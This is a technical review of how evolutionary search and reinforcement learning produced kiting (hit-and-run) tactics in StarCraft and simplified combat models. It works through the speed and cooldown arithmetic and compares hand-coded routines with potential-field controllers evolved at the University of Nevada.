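# Emergent kiting in evolved game agents: when evolution and learning find hit-and-run tactics that nobody programmed

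## What kiting is, when it pays, and what "not programmed" can mean

Kiting is a hit-and-run tactic in video games. A unit with a long-range weapon shoots at an enemy, backs away while the weapon reloads, and shoots again, so a slower or shorter-ranged enemy spends most of the fight walking and does little damage. Several research groups have reported kiting in game agents they had evolved or trained, although nobody had programmed a kiting routine into them. Such a report is less impressive if the units in the fight made the tactic hard to miss, or if the designers had supplied much of it in some other form.

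Many of these experiments use real-time strategy games, especially Blizzard's StarCraft and StarCraft II. Players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies in real time instead of taking turns, and they can command each unit separately if they click fast enough. They call long-term planning macro, and the moment-to-moment control of units in a fight micro, short for micromanagement. Kiting is a standard part of micro. In *Game Guide*, on Blizzard's StarCraft II site, Nebu explains how ranged units can kite melee units, which have to stand next to a target to hurt it. The ranged units run, stop, fire and repeat until the attackers are dead. Real armies have used hit-and-run tactics since antiquity, and the horse archers of the Eurasian steppe excelled at them.

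### One cycle, step by step

Schneider and Buro (2015), in *StarCraft Unit Motion*, describe a simple example in which one dragoon, which shoots, fights one zealot, which has to get close to strike. The dragoon moves into range and fires. It then has to wait a fixed time, the cooldown, before it can fire again. During the cooldown it can do no damage wherever it stands, so it retreats while the zealot chases it. As the cooldown ends, the dragoon turns, moves back into range if it has gone too far, stops and fires, and the cycle repeats.

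Kiting works because a unit can move while its weapon reloads. If it is back in position when the weapon is ready, it fires as often as a unit that stands still, so running doesn't reduce the damage it deals. The pursuer gains ground each time the unit stops to shoot, because an attacking unit in StarCraft can, with rare exceptions, neither move nor fire again until the attack is over.

### When the cycle can go on for ever

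A little algebra settles whether the pursuer ever catches up. Let v_r be the speed of the ranged unit, v_m the speed of the melee unit, c the cooldown, and w the length of the stop for each shot, including the time to turn, fire and get moving again. One cycle lasts c. For c − w of it the ranged unit runs, and the gap between the two grows by (v_r − v_m)(c − w). For the remaining w it stands while the melee unit keeps coming, and the gap shrinks by v_m·w. The cycle can repeat without end if the gain covers the loss:

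(v_r − v_m)(c − w) ≥ v_m·w

Collecting the terms in w gives

w ≤ c(1 − v_m/v_r).

In other words, the ranged unit must run at least as far in the time c − w as the melee unit walks in the whole of c. This condition doesn't depend on weapon range. Range still matters at the start, because the first gap must be wide enough that the melee unit can't close it during one stop. But if the ranged unit's stops are too long, the melee unit will still catch it, only later.

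*Neuroevolution for RTS Micro*, a 2018 paper by Gajurel, Louis and colleagues on evolving neural networks to control such fights, lists values for the most common pairing in this literature. The vulture, a fast, fragile StarCraft vehicle, has speed 4.96, range 5 and cooldown 1.26. The zealot has speed 3.15 and range 0.1. The zealot moves at 0.635 times the vulture's speed, so the longest the vulture can stop in each cooldown without the zealot gaining ground is 1.26 × 0.365, or about 0.46. The table below gives the balance for four stop lengths, assuming the vulture fires its first shot from the edge of its range.

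| Stop w | Gap gained while running | Gap lost while stopped | Net per cycle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.28 | 0 | +2.28 | Endless, with time to spare |
| 0.25 | 1.83 | 0.79 | +1.04 | Endless |
| 0.46 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | Just endless |
| 0.60 | 1.19 | 1.89 | −0.70 | Five safe stops, caught during the sixth |

Schneider and Buro measured one part of a real stop, the delay between an order to move and the first change of position. They moved every type of StarCraft unit back and forth, took fifty samples of each, and found an average delay of about 6 frames. Usunier, Synnaeve and colleagues (2016), in *Episodic Exploration for Deep Deterministic Policies*, put the game at about 24 frames a second, which makes the delay about a quarter of a second. The vulture table gives no unit for its cooldowns, but if they are in seconds, which is the natural reading, this delay alone takes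 up more than half of the allowance. Schneider and Buro's program planned its fights in a simplified simulator that at first ignored the delay, so units that were safe in the simulator got hit in the real game.

Expert players can avoid the stop, at least with the vulture. TeamSAIDA's *Combat : Vulture vs Zealot*, the documentation of a learning task built on StarCraft, describes how professionals commonly alternate the patrol and move commands so that the vulture attacks without halting. This brings w close to zero, so the vulture has more distance than it needs in every cycle.

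With the same figures, kiting lets five vultures kill 25 zealots instead of two. A vulture shot does 20 damage and a zealot has 100 hit points, so five vultures firing together kill one zealot per volley. At one volley per 1.26 time units, killing all 25 takes about 31.5 time units. If the vultures stand still, the zealots cross the 4.9 units of open ground in about 1.6 time units, by which time the vultures have fired twice and killed two of them. The other 23 strike for 16 damage each, and each vulture has 80 hit points. If all 23 can reach a target, their second round of blows kills the last vulture before it fires again.

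Much of that depends on speed. If the vulture is slowed to the zealot's 3.15, running keeps the gap from closing but no longer widens it. Each stop of length w then uses up 3.15 × w of the 4.9 units that the vulture starts with. With stops of 0.25 it gets six free shots before the zealot reaches it, and with stops of 0.46 it gets only three. Changing unit speeds is therefore a useful test of whether an agent is really kiting.

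In some respects, the calculation makes kiting look more effective than it is. It assumes that the five vultures never waste a shot and that one pursuer, or a tight bunch of them, chases in a straight line across open ground. In 31.5 time units a zealot walks about 99 units of distance, some twenty times the vulture's range. On a small map the vultures therefore have to run in curves, and a pursuer can cut across a curve. If zealots start on all sides, the vultures can't run away from all of them at once. A controller that handles these conditions has solved a harder problem than the inequality describes.

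### Kiting written by hand

A programmer who knows the cycle can code it directly, without evolution or learning. The version that later authors cite is in *Kiting in RTS Games Using Influence Maps* (2012) by Uriarte and Ontañón, who built the behaviour for Nova, a program that plays StarCraft. They also call it "attack and flee".

An influence map is a grid over the battlefield with a number in each cell. Every unit adds influence to the cells around it, and the influence fades with distance. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-based Scripts* (2026) uses −16 for an enemy's own cell and −9, −4 and −1 for the rings around it, out to a square of 7 by 7 cells. Friendly units contribute the same amounts with a plus sign. A unit that has just fired can flee by moving to the nearby cell with the highest value. If the values are added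 together, as they were in early influence maps, a cell between two enemies has a lower value than a cell beside one, so the same rule also steers the unit away from being surrounded.

In *On the Development of Intelligent Agents for MOBA Games*, Silva and Chaimowicz (2017) compare their own agent with Uriarte and Ontañón's, and mention parts of the latter's method besides fleeing: a rule for when the unit can attack and when it should move; a ranking of enemies by distance, damage per second and a threat value that the programmers assigned by hand; and a check on which enemies the unit can kite.

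The check is there because kiting the wrong enemy is worse than not kiting at all. Three years later, *A Benchmark for StarCraft Intelligent Agents* (Uriarte and Ontañón, 2015) turned the conditions into test scenarios, which the website StarCraft AI describes. In "perfect kiting", the enemy is stronger but slower, and the unit loses if it attacks head-on but wins without taking damage if it manoeuvres carefully. In a second scenario, the unit can still win by hit and run, but it can't avoid some damage. In "sustained kiting", the unit only has to stay alive, like a scouting worker chased by a zealot. The inequality above roughly explains the difference between the first two scenarios. The enemy never reaches a kiter whose stops stay within the allowance, but it catches one that stops for longer, and the outcome then depends on whose health runs out first.

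Nova scored 0.11 on perfect kiting, where scores run from −1 to 1, while the three other programs on the leaderboard all scored near −0.1. On sustained kiting, its worker survived for about 3 percent of the time limit. So a hand-written routine can beat otherwise strong programs and still fail at a task closely related to the one it was written for.

Much cruder scripts also count as kiting. Schneider and Buro use one that picks the move towards the nearest enemy when it is time for a unit to attack, and the move that takes the unit farthest from the nearest enemy when it is time to retreat. It targets the enemy with the most damage per frame relative to its remaining health. Nearly the whole tactic fits in a few lines of code, which helps explain how a blind search could stumble on it.

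### Two ways to search for a controller

A unit's controller is the rule, program or neural network that turns what the unit perceives into its next action. Evolutionary search starts with a population of controllers, often random ones, and tests each in a fight. A fitness function scores the result, for example as the damage done minus the damage suffered. The better scorers become parents. The algorithm copies them with small random changes (mutation), usually also mixes parts of two parents (crossover), and sends the offspring into the next round of fights. After dozens or hundreds of generations, the population may contain controllers that no one would have written. What the algorithm mutates depends on the representation, which is the form in which researchers choose to write controllers down. It can be a short list of numbers in a fixed formula, the connections of a neural network,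 or the text of a program. The search can only find behaviours that the representation can express.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single controller, called a policy, from experience. The agent acts, the game returns a reward, and the algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Usunier and colleagues, who trained networks to command whole squads in StarCraft, used the damage inflicted minus the damage incurred between two moments as the reward. To improve, the agent must also try actions other than those it currently rates best, and they found this exploration to be the hard part. Random actions mostly scatter the squad, which then loses quickly without producing any useful experience. They instead altered a small part of the network at random before each fight and left it unchanged until the fight ended, so that the units at least behaved consistently.

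Kiting is hard for this kind of learner because a step backwards brings no immediate reward. The benefit comes a second later, when the enemy's blow misses, and only if the unit keeps moving away for the next few steps. Evolution avoids this problem because the fitness function scores the whole fight, but the score doesn't show which parts of the behaviour helped.

Both methods need an opponent, and many experiments use a scripted one that follows fixed rules and does not learn. A script that always chases the nearest enemy is close to the ideal opponent for a kiting unit.

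### Where a designer can put a tactic in

The most obvious way to program kiting is to code the routine itself. *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro* (2018) gives the search a ready-made kiting procedure with three adjustable numbers: how far from the target the unit starts to kite, how long it waits after each shot before moving, and how far it retreats before attacking again. Evolution can tune these numbers very well, and the result may outplay a person, but the tactic was coded from the start. The wording of a paper is not a reliable guide to whether a tactic was coded. *Comparing Two Representations for Evolving Micro* says of earlier work that vultures "learned to kite", then explains that the kiting, the choice of targets and the fleeing were all hard-coded, and that a genetic algorithm tuned the parameters.

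Even when nobody programs the kiting routine, an agent's inputs and actions can supply much of it. An agent that receives its own cooldown as an input has the exact signal it needs to time the cycle. Usunier and colleagues mention an earlier learning agent that had only two ready-made actions, fight and retreat, so it only had to learn when to retreat. The help is less obvious in TeamSAIDA's task, where the agent can move in a chosen direction or patrol but has no attack command. The designers judged patrol, which attacks nearby enemies automatically, to be more efficient. The list of actions therefore already reflects the knowledge that vultures fight best on the move.

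A designer can also encourage kiting through the score. If the score rewarded an agent for keeping its distance, kiting would be no surprise. Rewarding damage dealt and penalising damage taken is much more neutral, although it does favour tactics that avoid blows. TeamSAIDA gives only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It also tells users that they will have to reshape this reward to make learning faster or better, and a user who does so with kiting in mind may reintroduce the encouragement to kite that the designers had left out.

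Rules for scoring positions can have the same effect in an agent that does not learn. Silva and Chaimowicz wrote such an agent by hand for League of Legends, a game in which each player controls a single hero. The agent kited even though it had no kiting module. One part of the program preferred positions as far from enemies as possible while keeping them within the hero's range. Another part indicated when the hero could attack and when it should walk. Silva and Chaimowicz call the resulting behaviour emergent, and they are right in the sense that the program contains no explicit instruction to kite. But staying at the edge of your range, attacking when you can and moving when you can't is very close to a definition of kiting.

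Finally, the choice of units and opponent is easy to overlook, but it fixes their speeds before the search begins. By the inequality, a fast shooter can kite a slow pursuer endlessly, but not one of equal speed. *sc2 ai mini games*, a collection of StarCraft II training maps, includes a map that sets two stalkers, which are ranged units, against three zealots and lists kiting as its target skill. The map gives 5 points for each zealot defeated and subtracts 1 for each stalker lost. The stalkers stay damaged when three new zealots appear, so an agent that avoids damage lasts longer and collects more points, even though the score has no term for damage or distance.

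Every experiment has to make choices of this kind, since a controller needs inputs, a score and an opponent. These choices don't make a reported discovery worthless, but they do affect how much the agent discovered. An agent that finds kiting with raw positions, a bare win-or-lose reward and a varied set of opponents has discovered much more than one that picks between "fight" and "retreat" against a single zealot.

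### Not coded and not expected

In this report, a tactic is emergent if it appears without being written into either the controller or the fitness function. The designers may still have expected it. People often confuse the two because "nobody programmed it" sounds like "nobody thought of it".

TeamSAIDA's task shows how a tactic can be emergent without being unexpected. The documentation describes the alternating patrol and move commands that a properly trained agent should end up using, but the reward has no term for them. An agent that learned this pattern would show an emergent tactic that its designers had expected. Gajurel and colleagues also chose their units expecting evolution to exploit the vultures' speed and range. Such expectations are hard to avoid in StarCraft, where the game's maker recommends kiting to its customers and researchers pick vultures and zealots because every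 player knows how that fight should go. Unexpected tactics are rarer, and they are more likely to appear where the score rewards something the designers had not thought through.

The two claims also need different evidence. Anyone with the code can check whether it contains a kiting routine, a retreat action or a bonus for distance. But the code can't show whether the designers were surprised. The best evidence for that is what they wrote before the run, and most papers appear only afterwards, when the authors already know what their agents did.

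## An attacker and a fixed defender on a line

In *Evolution of Kiting Behavior in a Two Player Combat Problem* (IEEE Conference on Games, 2019), Pavlos Androulakakis and Zachariah Fuchs of the University of Cincinnati reduced the fight to nearly its simplest form. According to the abstract, the defender can't leave the origin, and the attacker moves back and forth at constant speed. The attacker's score is the damage it inflicts minus the damage it suffers. Its feedback controller picks each move based on the current state of the fight instead of following a timetable. The controller is a vector, or list of numbers, which an evolutionary algorithm improves.

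A defender that can't move can't catch the attacker, so the speed condition for endless kiting holds automatically. The attacker retreats to get out of the defender's range while its own weapon reloads, rather than to escape pursuit.

### When leaving the defender's range pays

In this invented example, the defender stays at position 0 and does 3 damage per second to an attacker closer than 5. The attacker has a shorter range of 4. Its weapon does 10 damage per shot, fires instantly and takes 4 seconds to reload. The attacker starts at 6 with a loaded weapon and can move at speed 1 or stand still. The fight lasts 40 seconds, and neither side can die.

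If the attacker walks in to 4 and stays there, it fires every 4 seconds and takes 12 damage between shots, so each cycle scores 10 − 12 = −2 points. Staying away would be better, since it scores 0. If the attacker instead walks back to 6 after each shot and returns, the round trip takes exactly 4 seconds, so it fires just as often but spends only 2 of those seconds in range. Each cycle then scores 10 − 6 = 4 points. Over the whole fight, standing at 4 scores −17, while moving between 4 and 6 scores +40.

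In general, let g be the distance by which the defender outranges the attacker, v the attacker's speed, c its cooldown, a the damage of its shot and r the defender's damage per second. Going out and coming back keeps the attacker in range for 2g/v seconds per shot, while standing still keeps it there for c seconds. Swinging in and out therefore beats standing in range if

2g/v < c,

and it beats staying away altogether if

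a > 2gr/v.

The attacker must be able to leave the defender's range and return before its weapon is ready, and a shot must be worth more than the damage taken on the trip. If g were zero or negative, the attacker would have no reason to move, because it could shoot from just outside the defender's range without taking damage. On the line, the tactic therefore makes sense only when the defender has the longer range. In StarCraft, by contrast, the kiting unit usually outranges its enemy.

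The type of weapon matters too. If the defender fired single, instant shots and also needed 4 seconds to reload, it would hit a moving attacker once per visit and a stationary one once every 4 seconds, so moving would gain nothing. But if the damage faded with distance instead of stopping at a fixed range, even a short step back during the reload would reduce it. *Encouraging Attacker Retreat through Defender Cooperation*, an earlier study by Fuchs and Khargonekar, uses a penalty of this kind. At each moment, the attacker's penalty is a constant plus a term for each protecting agent that shrinks with the square of that agent's distance.

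### How a list of numbers becomes a rule

The attacker in the example needs to know when to turn round. Let x be its distance from the defender and τ the time left until its weapon is ready. One possible rule is to move in if

τ ≤ p(x − q)

and to move out otherwise. The whole controller is then the vector (p, q). With p = 1 and q = 4, the attacker turns back when the remaining reload time equals the time it needs to walk to its firing position. That produces the swing between 4 and 6. Other vectors produce other behaviour from the same formula. If q is 5, for instance, the attacker dithers at the edge of the defender's range and never gets close enough to shoot.

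The table keeps q at 4 and varies p. The last column gives the average score in a long fight.

| p | What the attacker does after a shot | Seconds between shots | Seconds in range per shot | Score per 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Hovers close to 4 | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | Retreats to 5.33, then creeps back | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | Retreats to 6 and walks back | 4 | 2 | +4 |
| 0.5 | Retreats to 6.67 and returns late | 5.33 | 2 | +3 |
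| 0 | Retreats to 8 and returns very late | 8 | 2 | +2 |

Between p = 3 and p = 1, evolution could improve the attacker in small steps, without any built-in notion of hit and run. Each small reduction in p lengthens the retreat slightly and raises the score a little, so the change survives and becomes the starting point for the next. Above 3 the score is flat, because the attacker never leaves the defender's range and a slightly longer retreat saves it nothing. A population that started there would need a lucky jump to below 3. The formula also makes kiting easier to find, because it already contains the cooldown and the distance and compares them in the way kiting requires.

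A timetable would be simpler to write down, but a small change in starting position can make it fail. "In for 2 seconds, out for 2 seconds" gives the perfect swing from a start at 6. From a start at 7, it moves the attacker between 7 and 5, and the attacker never fires. Under the feedback rule, an attacker starting at 7 walks in for 3 seconds, shoots and carries on as before.

Androulakakis and Fuchs used a more flexible encoding in a later project with Alexander Von Moll of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Evolutionary Design of Cooperative Predation Strategies* describes a controller evolved for two predators hunting a flock of 40 simulated prey. Each predator reduces the positions of all the animals to four distances: to the nearest prey, from each of the two predators to the centre of the flock, and between the predators. The controller is a set of up to ten anchor points, each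 with a position in this four-dimensional space, a weight and one of five behaviours. At each moment the predator multiplies the distance from its current situation to each anchor point by that point's weight, then carries out the behaviour of the point with the smallest result. The predator therefore uses a point's behaviour less often if its weight is large. The whole controller has at most 60 entries.

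Lists in this form are easy to breed because a child can take each anchor point from the matching place in either parent's list, chosen at random. A minor mutation, with a 10 percent chance per point, shifts the point's position and weight, which moves the boundary between two behaviours. A major mutation, with a 1 percent chance, swaps the behaviour itself. The population had 190 controllers, and each generation added 190 children. The algorithm then kept the best 30 percent of the combined group and filled the remaining places from the rest, so some weaker controllers survived. It ran for 100 generations and scored every controller on the same nine starting positions.

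The same encoding could express the kiting rule. With distance and cooldown as the two axes, and two equally weighted anchor points, one marked "in" and the other "out", the boundary between them is a straight line, as in the formula with p and q. But the encoding doesn't force the line to slope the right way, so the correct slope would have to evolve.

The five predator behaviours that Von Moll and colleagues wrote were much more elaborate than "in" and "out": chasing the nearest prey, heading for the densest part of the flock, flanking it, and moving towards or away from the other predator while approaching the flock. In the terms used for StarCraft micro, these are coded tactics, and evolution only determined when to use each one.

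### What an exact answer is good for

In the constructed example, a few lines of arithmetic give the best possible score. Shots are at least 4 seconds apart and the attacker can't fire before the 2-second mark, so at most ten shots fit into the fight. The attacker spends at least 1 second in range before its first shot and at least 2 seconds between any two shots. With n shots, its score is therefore at most

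10n − 3(1 + 2(n − 1)) = 4n + 3,

which is 43 for ten shots. The regular swing earns 40.

The missing 3 points come from the end of the fight. If the tenth shot falls on the final instant, the attacker never has to walk out again. A slightly slower swing, with p at about 0.895, produces this timing. A search that scored controllers only on 40-second fights would therefore favour 0.895 over 1. The resulting controller would be partly adapted to the length of the test, but a person who looked only at the trajectories would probably see ordinary kiting with slightly sloppy timing.

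Fuchs had worked on exact solutions before he turned to evolved controllers. The standard tool is the differential game, a mathematical contest in which each side steers continuously and tries to get its best result against the other. In *Turret Lock-on in an Engage or Retreat Game*, Von Moll and Fuchs solve one with a mobile attacker and a stationary defender on a plane. The defender has a gun turret that turns at a limited speed. The attacker must either ram the defender or withdraw to a safe zone. It incurs a penalty for every second the turret is locked on, and a larger one if it attacks, because the defender holds fire during a retreat. Withdrawing adds a fixed penalty.

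The solution gives the attacker's best move from any position once the turret has locked on. With the values in Von Moll and Fuchs's plots, the penalty for attacking from a distance d is 1.5(d − 1), and the penalty for retreating from a point level with the defender is 7. The attacker should therefore charge if it is closer than about 5.7 and withdraw if it is farther away. A researcher could check an evolved controller against this boundary point by point. But Von Moll and Fuchs had to compute parts of the solution numerically, even though the game has only two players and one of them can't move.

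These games don't produce kiting, because each choice is final. Ramming the defender or reaching the safe zone ends the game. In the basic version of the earlier game by Fuchs and Khargonekar, the attacker commits at the start to either engaging or retreating. An attacker with a reloading weapon faces that choice again after every shot, and in the constructed example the best choice alternates between the two.

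There is no exact solution for the two predators and their flock, so Von Moll and colleagues compared their evolved controllers with simple hand-written strategies. On the nine training starts, the best controller caught 20 percent more prey than predators that always chased the nearest animal. On 1,000 new starts, simple pursuit won fewer than 14 percent of the time, and never by more than 23 percent. This is good evidence that the controller wasn't merely fitted to the nine training starts. The comparison doesn't measure how much better a perfect pair of predators would do, which could be a few percent or much more.

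### What disappears on the line

The model's biggest omission is pursuit. The defender never moves, so the attacker can retreat as far as it likes without having to judge whether an enemy is gaining on it, look for open ground or avoid corners. A controller that plays perfectly on the line could therefore lose immediately to an enemy that chases it, such as a zealot in StarCraft.

The line also leaves out teammates. If the constructed example had a second attacker, and the defender could fire at only one attacker at a time, the two going in together would fire two shots per cycle and take 6 damage between them, for a score of +14. If they took turns, the defender would always have a target, and the score would fall to +8. The rule with p and q can't coordinate them because it has no input for a partner's position.

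The predator controller did have such an input, and it mattered. Two predators that always chase the nearest prey can end up side by side, and then they make identical moves and hunt the same animal. The evolved pair also mostly chased the nearest prey, but they moved apart when they got too close to each other. In one recorded run, one predator spent 99.6 percent of its time in simple pursuit and the other 93.4 percent, with nearly all the rest spent flanking. A small share of the behaviour can make much of the difference, and it is easy to miss in a summary of what an agent usually does.

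Finally, the defender never adapts. In the constructed example, its weapon is useless for half of every cycle. If it could save that firepower for the attacker's next visit, the attacker would take 12 damage per visit instead of 6, and moving in and out would be no better than standing still.

### Was kiting the goal from the start?

The title of the 2019 paper doesn't by itself show whether the study set out to find kiting or found it while studying combat in general. The title emphasises kiting, but people usually choose a title after they have their results.

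Androulakakis and Fuchs's first reference is the paper in which Uriarte and Ontañón coded kiting by hand, so they knew the tactic from games and presented their work in that context. They also cite *An engage or retreat differential game with an escort region* (Fuchs and Khargonekar, 2014), which belongs to the same line of research as the games above, and adding a reloading weapon is a natural next step in that research.

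In their other work, they also seem to like picking a known manoeuvre and studying how evolution arrives at it, so kiting was probably another such choice. The University of Cincinnati's *Zachariah Fuchs* page lists a 2018 paper on evolving a "turn circle intercept" controller and a 2019 paper on how the choice of representation affects the evolution of a variable-speed version. *The Effects of Initial Condition Selection* (Androulakakis and Fuchs, 2021) returned to the same manoeuvre and varied the starting conditions.

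The set-up would have made kiting easy to predict in any case. An attacker that can only move in or out has few sensible plans: keep away, stay in range, or alternate between the two. If the weapons meet the two conditions above, the arithmetic shows that alternating wins. Kiting can still be emergent here, even though it was predictable.

However, evolution doesn't always produce the tactic that researchers expect. Von Moll and colleagues set out to show emergent cooperation like that of hunting animals, and they included behaviours that could have supported it. But their predators did little herding, and the best controller had no anchor points for moving towards or away from the partner. The researchers suggest that herding may have been unnecessary with the score and prey they chose, since a single predator could catch a single prey without help.

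## Kiting first coded, then left out: the Nevada potential-field experiments

The attacker on the line never had to outrun anyone, but Sushil Louis, Siming Liu and their colleagues at the University of Nevada, Reno, spent several years on fights in which the enemy chases the attacker, mostly vultures against zealots. The group first wrote kiting into the controller and let evolution tune it. Later they removed the routine and ran the same kind of battle again, so comparing the results gives a rough idea of how much of the tactic the routine had supplied.

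### A routine with fourteen numbers

In *Evolving Effective Microbehaviors in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Liu, Louis and Ballinger (2016) describe ECSLBot, a StarCraft program whose behaviour in a fight depends on 14 numbers. They tuned these numbers with a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary search that breeds strings of bits. Their earlier conference version, *Evolving Effective Micro Behaviors in RTS Game*, lists what each number does. Eight govern where units go and how they avoid bumping into each other, two govern the choice of target, and one sets the health at which a unit flees. The last three belong to a kiting routine, which the group later reused in *Co-evolving Real-Time Strategy Game Micro*.

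The kiting test set five vultures against 25 zealots in StarCraft itself, for at most 2,500 frames. Each dead zealot earned 200 points and each lost vulture cost 150. The best controllers in the random first generation already scored about 3,217, equivalent to 16 zealots, and thirty generations later the best scored 3,660, equivalent to 18. Most of the final score therefore came from the coded kiting routine, before evolution had started. Over 30 fights, ECSLBot killed 17.83 zealots on average, hardly more than the 17.53 killed by Nova, Uriarte and Ontañón's program with hand-written kiting. UAlbertaBot, which had won a StarCraft tournament in 2013 but used the same logic for every kind of shooting unit, killed 3.33 and lost all its vultures.

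Five vultures can kill all 25 zealots in the time, according to Liu and colleagues' own unit figures, although the researchers write that this is impossible even in theory. The zealots have 4,000 hit points between them, and five vultures firing together do 100 damage every 30 frames, so 40 volleys would take 1,200 frames. A group that kills 18 zealots in 2,500 frames is firing only about a third as often as its weapons allow. The tuned routine was safe, but it fell far short of the ideal cycle, in which the vultures run without losing any shots.

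Evolution did determine how much to kite, which the routine left open. Against zealots, the best controller waited 1 frame after a shot before backing away. Against enemy vultures, which shoot just as far, the evolved wait was 10 or 12 frames, and the units mostly stood and fired. Nova kited enemy vultures too, and it lost 24 of 30 fights to UAlbertaBot, which switched kiting off against enemies of equal range. The program in Liu's (2015) doctoral dissertation, *Evolving Effective Micro Behaviors for Real-Time Strategy Games*, is designed to keep one set of numbers for melee enemies and another for ranged ones, and to switch between them according to the current target.

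### Pushes and pulls in place of the routine

In 2016 the group dropped the coded kiting routine. In *Comparing Two Representations for Evolving Micro in 3D RTS Games*, Liu and Louis built a controller from only an influence map, which picks a destination, and a set of potential fields, which steer each unit on the way. They tested it in FastEcslent, their laboratory's simulator, which copies StarCraft's units but lets them fly in three dimensions.

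Uriarte and Ontañón used an influence map to find somewhere to flee. The Nevada map finds somewhere to attack. Louis and Liu (2018), in *Multi-objective evolution for 3D RTS Micro*, give the influence of a unit on its own cell as

I = w₁·h + w₂·k + w₃,

where h is the unit's remaining health and k the remaining cooldown of its weapon, both as fractions. Evolution sets the three weights, the rate at which the influence fades with distance and the radius at which it ends. The units then head for the cell with the lowest total. With suitable weights, that cell holds a badly hurt zealot that has just struck and can't strike again yet.

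Potential fields come from robotics, where a goal pulls the robot towards it and each obstacle pushes it away. In the Nevada controllers, every field has the strength

c·x^e

and acts along the line between two units. The quantity x is the other unit's distance, health or remaining cooldown. Evolution chooses the coefficient c, which sets how strong the force is, and the exponent e, which sets how it changes as x grows. Each of the three quantities gets one pull and one push, with separate values for friends and enemies. That makes twelve fields, and a pull towards the target location is the thirteenth. At every tick of the simulation, the unit adds up all the forces and turns in the direction of the sum.

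Two fields are enough to keep a vulture at a distance from a zealot. Suppose the zealot pulls the vulture with a constant strength of 20 (c = 20, e = 0) and pushes it with a strength of 5,000/d (c = 5,000, e = −1), where d is the distance between them. At 500 the push is 10, so the vulture approaches. At 125 it is 40, so the vulture backs off. The two balance at 250, just inside the vulture's listed range of 256. If the zealot advances, the balance point moves with it and the vulture retreats. A fixed rule makes every unit fire at the nearest enemy in range, so evolution had to find only the movement half of kiting, which numbers like these four control.

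### The same battle with both controllers

Liu and Louis compared the old routine with the new fields in a fight between eight vultures and 100 zealots. Each zealot chased the nearest vulture until it was dead. The score was the damage done plus up to 400 points for each surviving vulture, depending on its health, for a maximum of 19,200. They ran the search 30 times for each controller, with 50 individuals over 60 generations.

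| | Coded routine | Potential fields |
|---|---|---|
| Bits to evolve | 51 | 226 |
| Best of first generation, mean of 30 runs | 14,901.9 | 5,227.1 |
| Best of last generation, mean of 30 runs | 17,975.0 | 18,706.5 |
| Best controller of all | 18,600 | 19,120 |
| The same controller from 1,000 random starts, mean | 15,853.7 | 7,902.0 |
| Standard deviation over those starts | 1,449.1 | 3,847.5 |

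In the training battle, the field controllers outscored the coded ones by 731.5 points on average. The margin was only about 4 percent, but it was consistent enough across runs that chance is very unlikely to explain it. The best field controller beat the best coded one by 520 points, although Liu and Louis print the difference as 720. The coded vultures spread out and split the zealots into small groups. The field vultures stayed together, so that each volley of eight shots, at 20 damage per shot, killed one zealot, and they moved away and came back between volleys. Liu and Louis call this hit and run, "essentially" kiting.

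The first generation is the best evidence that the tactic wasn't simply built into the fields. With the hand-coded routine, 50 random guesses were enough to reach 78 percent of the maximum score, but with the fields they reached only 27 percent, and the search had to find the rest. That gap reflects more than kiting, because the routine also contained rules for choosing targets and fleeing, which the random fields lacked. Still, it's hard to see how the score could have climbed from 5,227 to 18,706 unless the vultures had learned to keep away from 100 zealots while shooting them.

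That achievement carried over poorly to random starts, where the field controller kept only 41 percent of its best score while the coded controller kept 85 percent. (Liu and Louis give 30.02 and 80.02 percent, which don't match their own scores.) A score of 7,902 means about 49 dead zealots if no vulture survived, or 29 if all eight survived unhurt.

FastEcslent is deterministic, and the training battle always began from the same positions, so the same numbers always produced the same fight. Evolution could tune the fields to that one fight. A rule like "back away from your target after each shot" applies wherever the zealots start, but a sum of pushes from 100 zealots depends on where each of them is. A balance that works when they all come from one side can fail when they come from another. Liu and Louis suspected this kind of overfitting and proposed training on several layouts at once.

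### Two scores instead of one

Louis and Liu adopted that remedy in their next study and also replaced the single fitness score. When fitness is damage done minus damage received, evolution tends to get stuck on running away, because a vulture that flees at once scores zero and most clumsy attacks score less. A designer can correct this by giving one kind of damage more weight, but choosing the weight is guesswork. Liu and Louis had called their own factor of 400 "fairly arbitrary".

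The new study scored the two goals separately, as the fraction of the enemy's hit points destroyed and 1 minus the fraction of one's own hit points lost. One controller beats another only if it's at least as good on both scores and better on one. The controllers that no other controller beats form the Pareto front. The search algorithm, NSGA-II, favours controllers on or near this front and is designed to keep them spread along it. Cowards at (0, 1) and berserkers at (1, 0) can therefore both survive and produce offspring together. That could help a population develop kiting, which requires both dealing damage and avoiding it, although Louis and Liu didn't trace how any particular controller evolved.

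Louis and Liu set three vultures against 30 zealots in three layouts: two groups facing each other, the vultures surrounded by zealots, and the zealots surrounded by vultures. After 75 generations, the controller at one end of the front scored (0.87, 1.0), killing 26 of the 30 zealots and taking no damage. At the other end, (0.99, 0.32), the vultures did nearly all the possible damage, but two of them died. The first result is about as strong as evidence of kiting from a score can be, since three vultures standing still could not kill 26 pursuers without being hit. In early generations, surrounded vultures both did and took a lot of damage. Louis and Liu saw "kiting (or kiting-like) behavior" only in later generations.

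The gain was smaller in 100 unfamiliar, random layouts, where controllers from the last front killed about three more zealots than those from the first and saved about one more vulture.

This did not surprise the researchers, who had chosen three vultures against 30 zealots because they had worked out that an expert could, in theory, kite a whole group of zealots to death with a single vulture. Blizzard's official StarCraft advice page, *Terran Strategy*, also recommends hit and run for this pairing, with some vultures running from the zealots while others shoot from afar.

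### Five vultures and five zealots a side

Dubey, Ghantous and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization of Real-Time Strategy Micro*, moved on to mixed armies, with five vultures and five zealots on each side. Kiting is harder here because a vulture can outrun enemy zealots but not enemy vultures.

It also takes more numbers, because a vulture now needs separate fields for friendly vultures, friendly zealots, enemy vultures and enemy zealots. Each of these four groups has six fields with two numbers per field, which makes 48. The pull of the target adds two and the influence map five, for a total of 55. The zealots need another 55. Vultures and zealots on the same side share the fields that depend on the distance between them, so four of the 110 numbers are duplicates and 106 remain.

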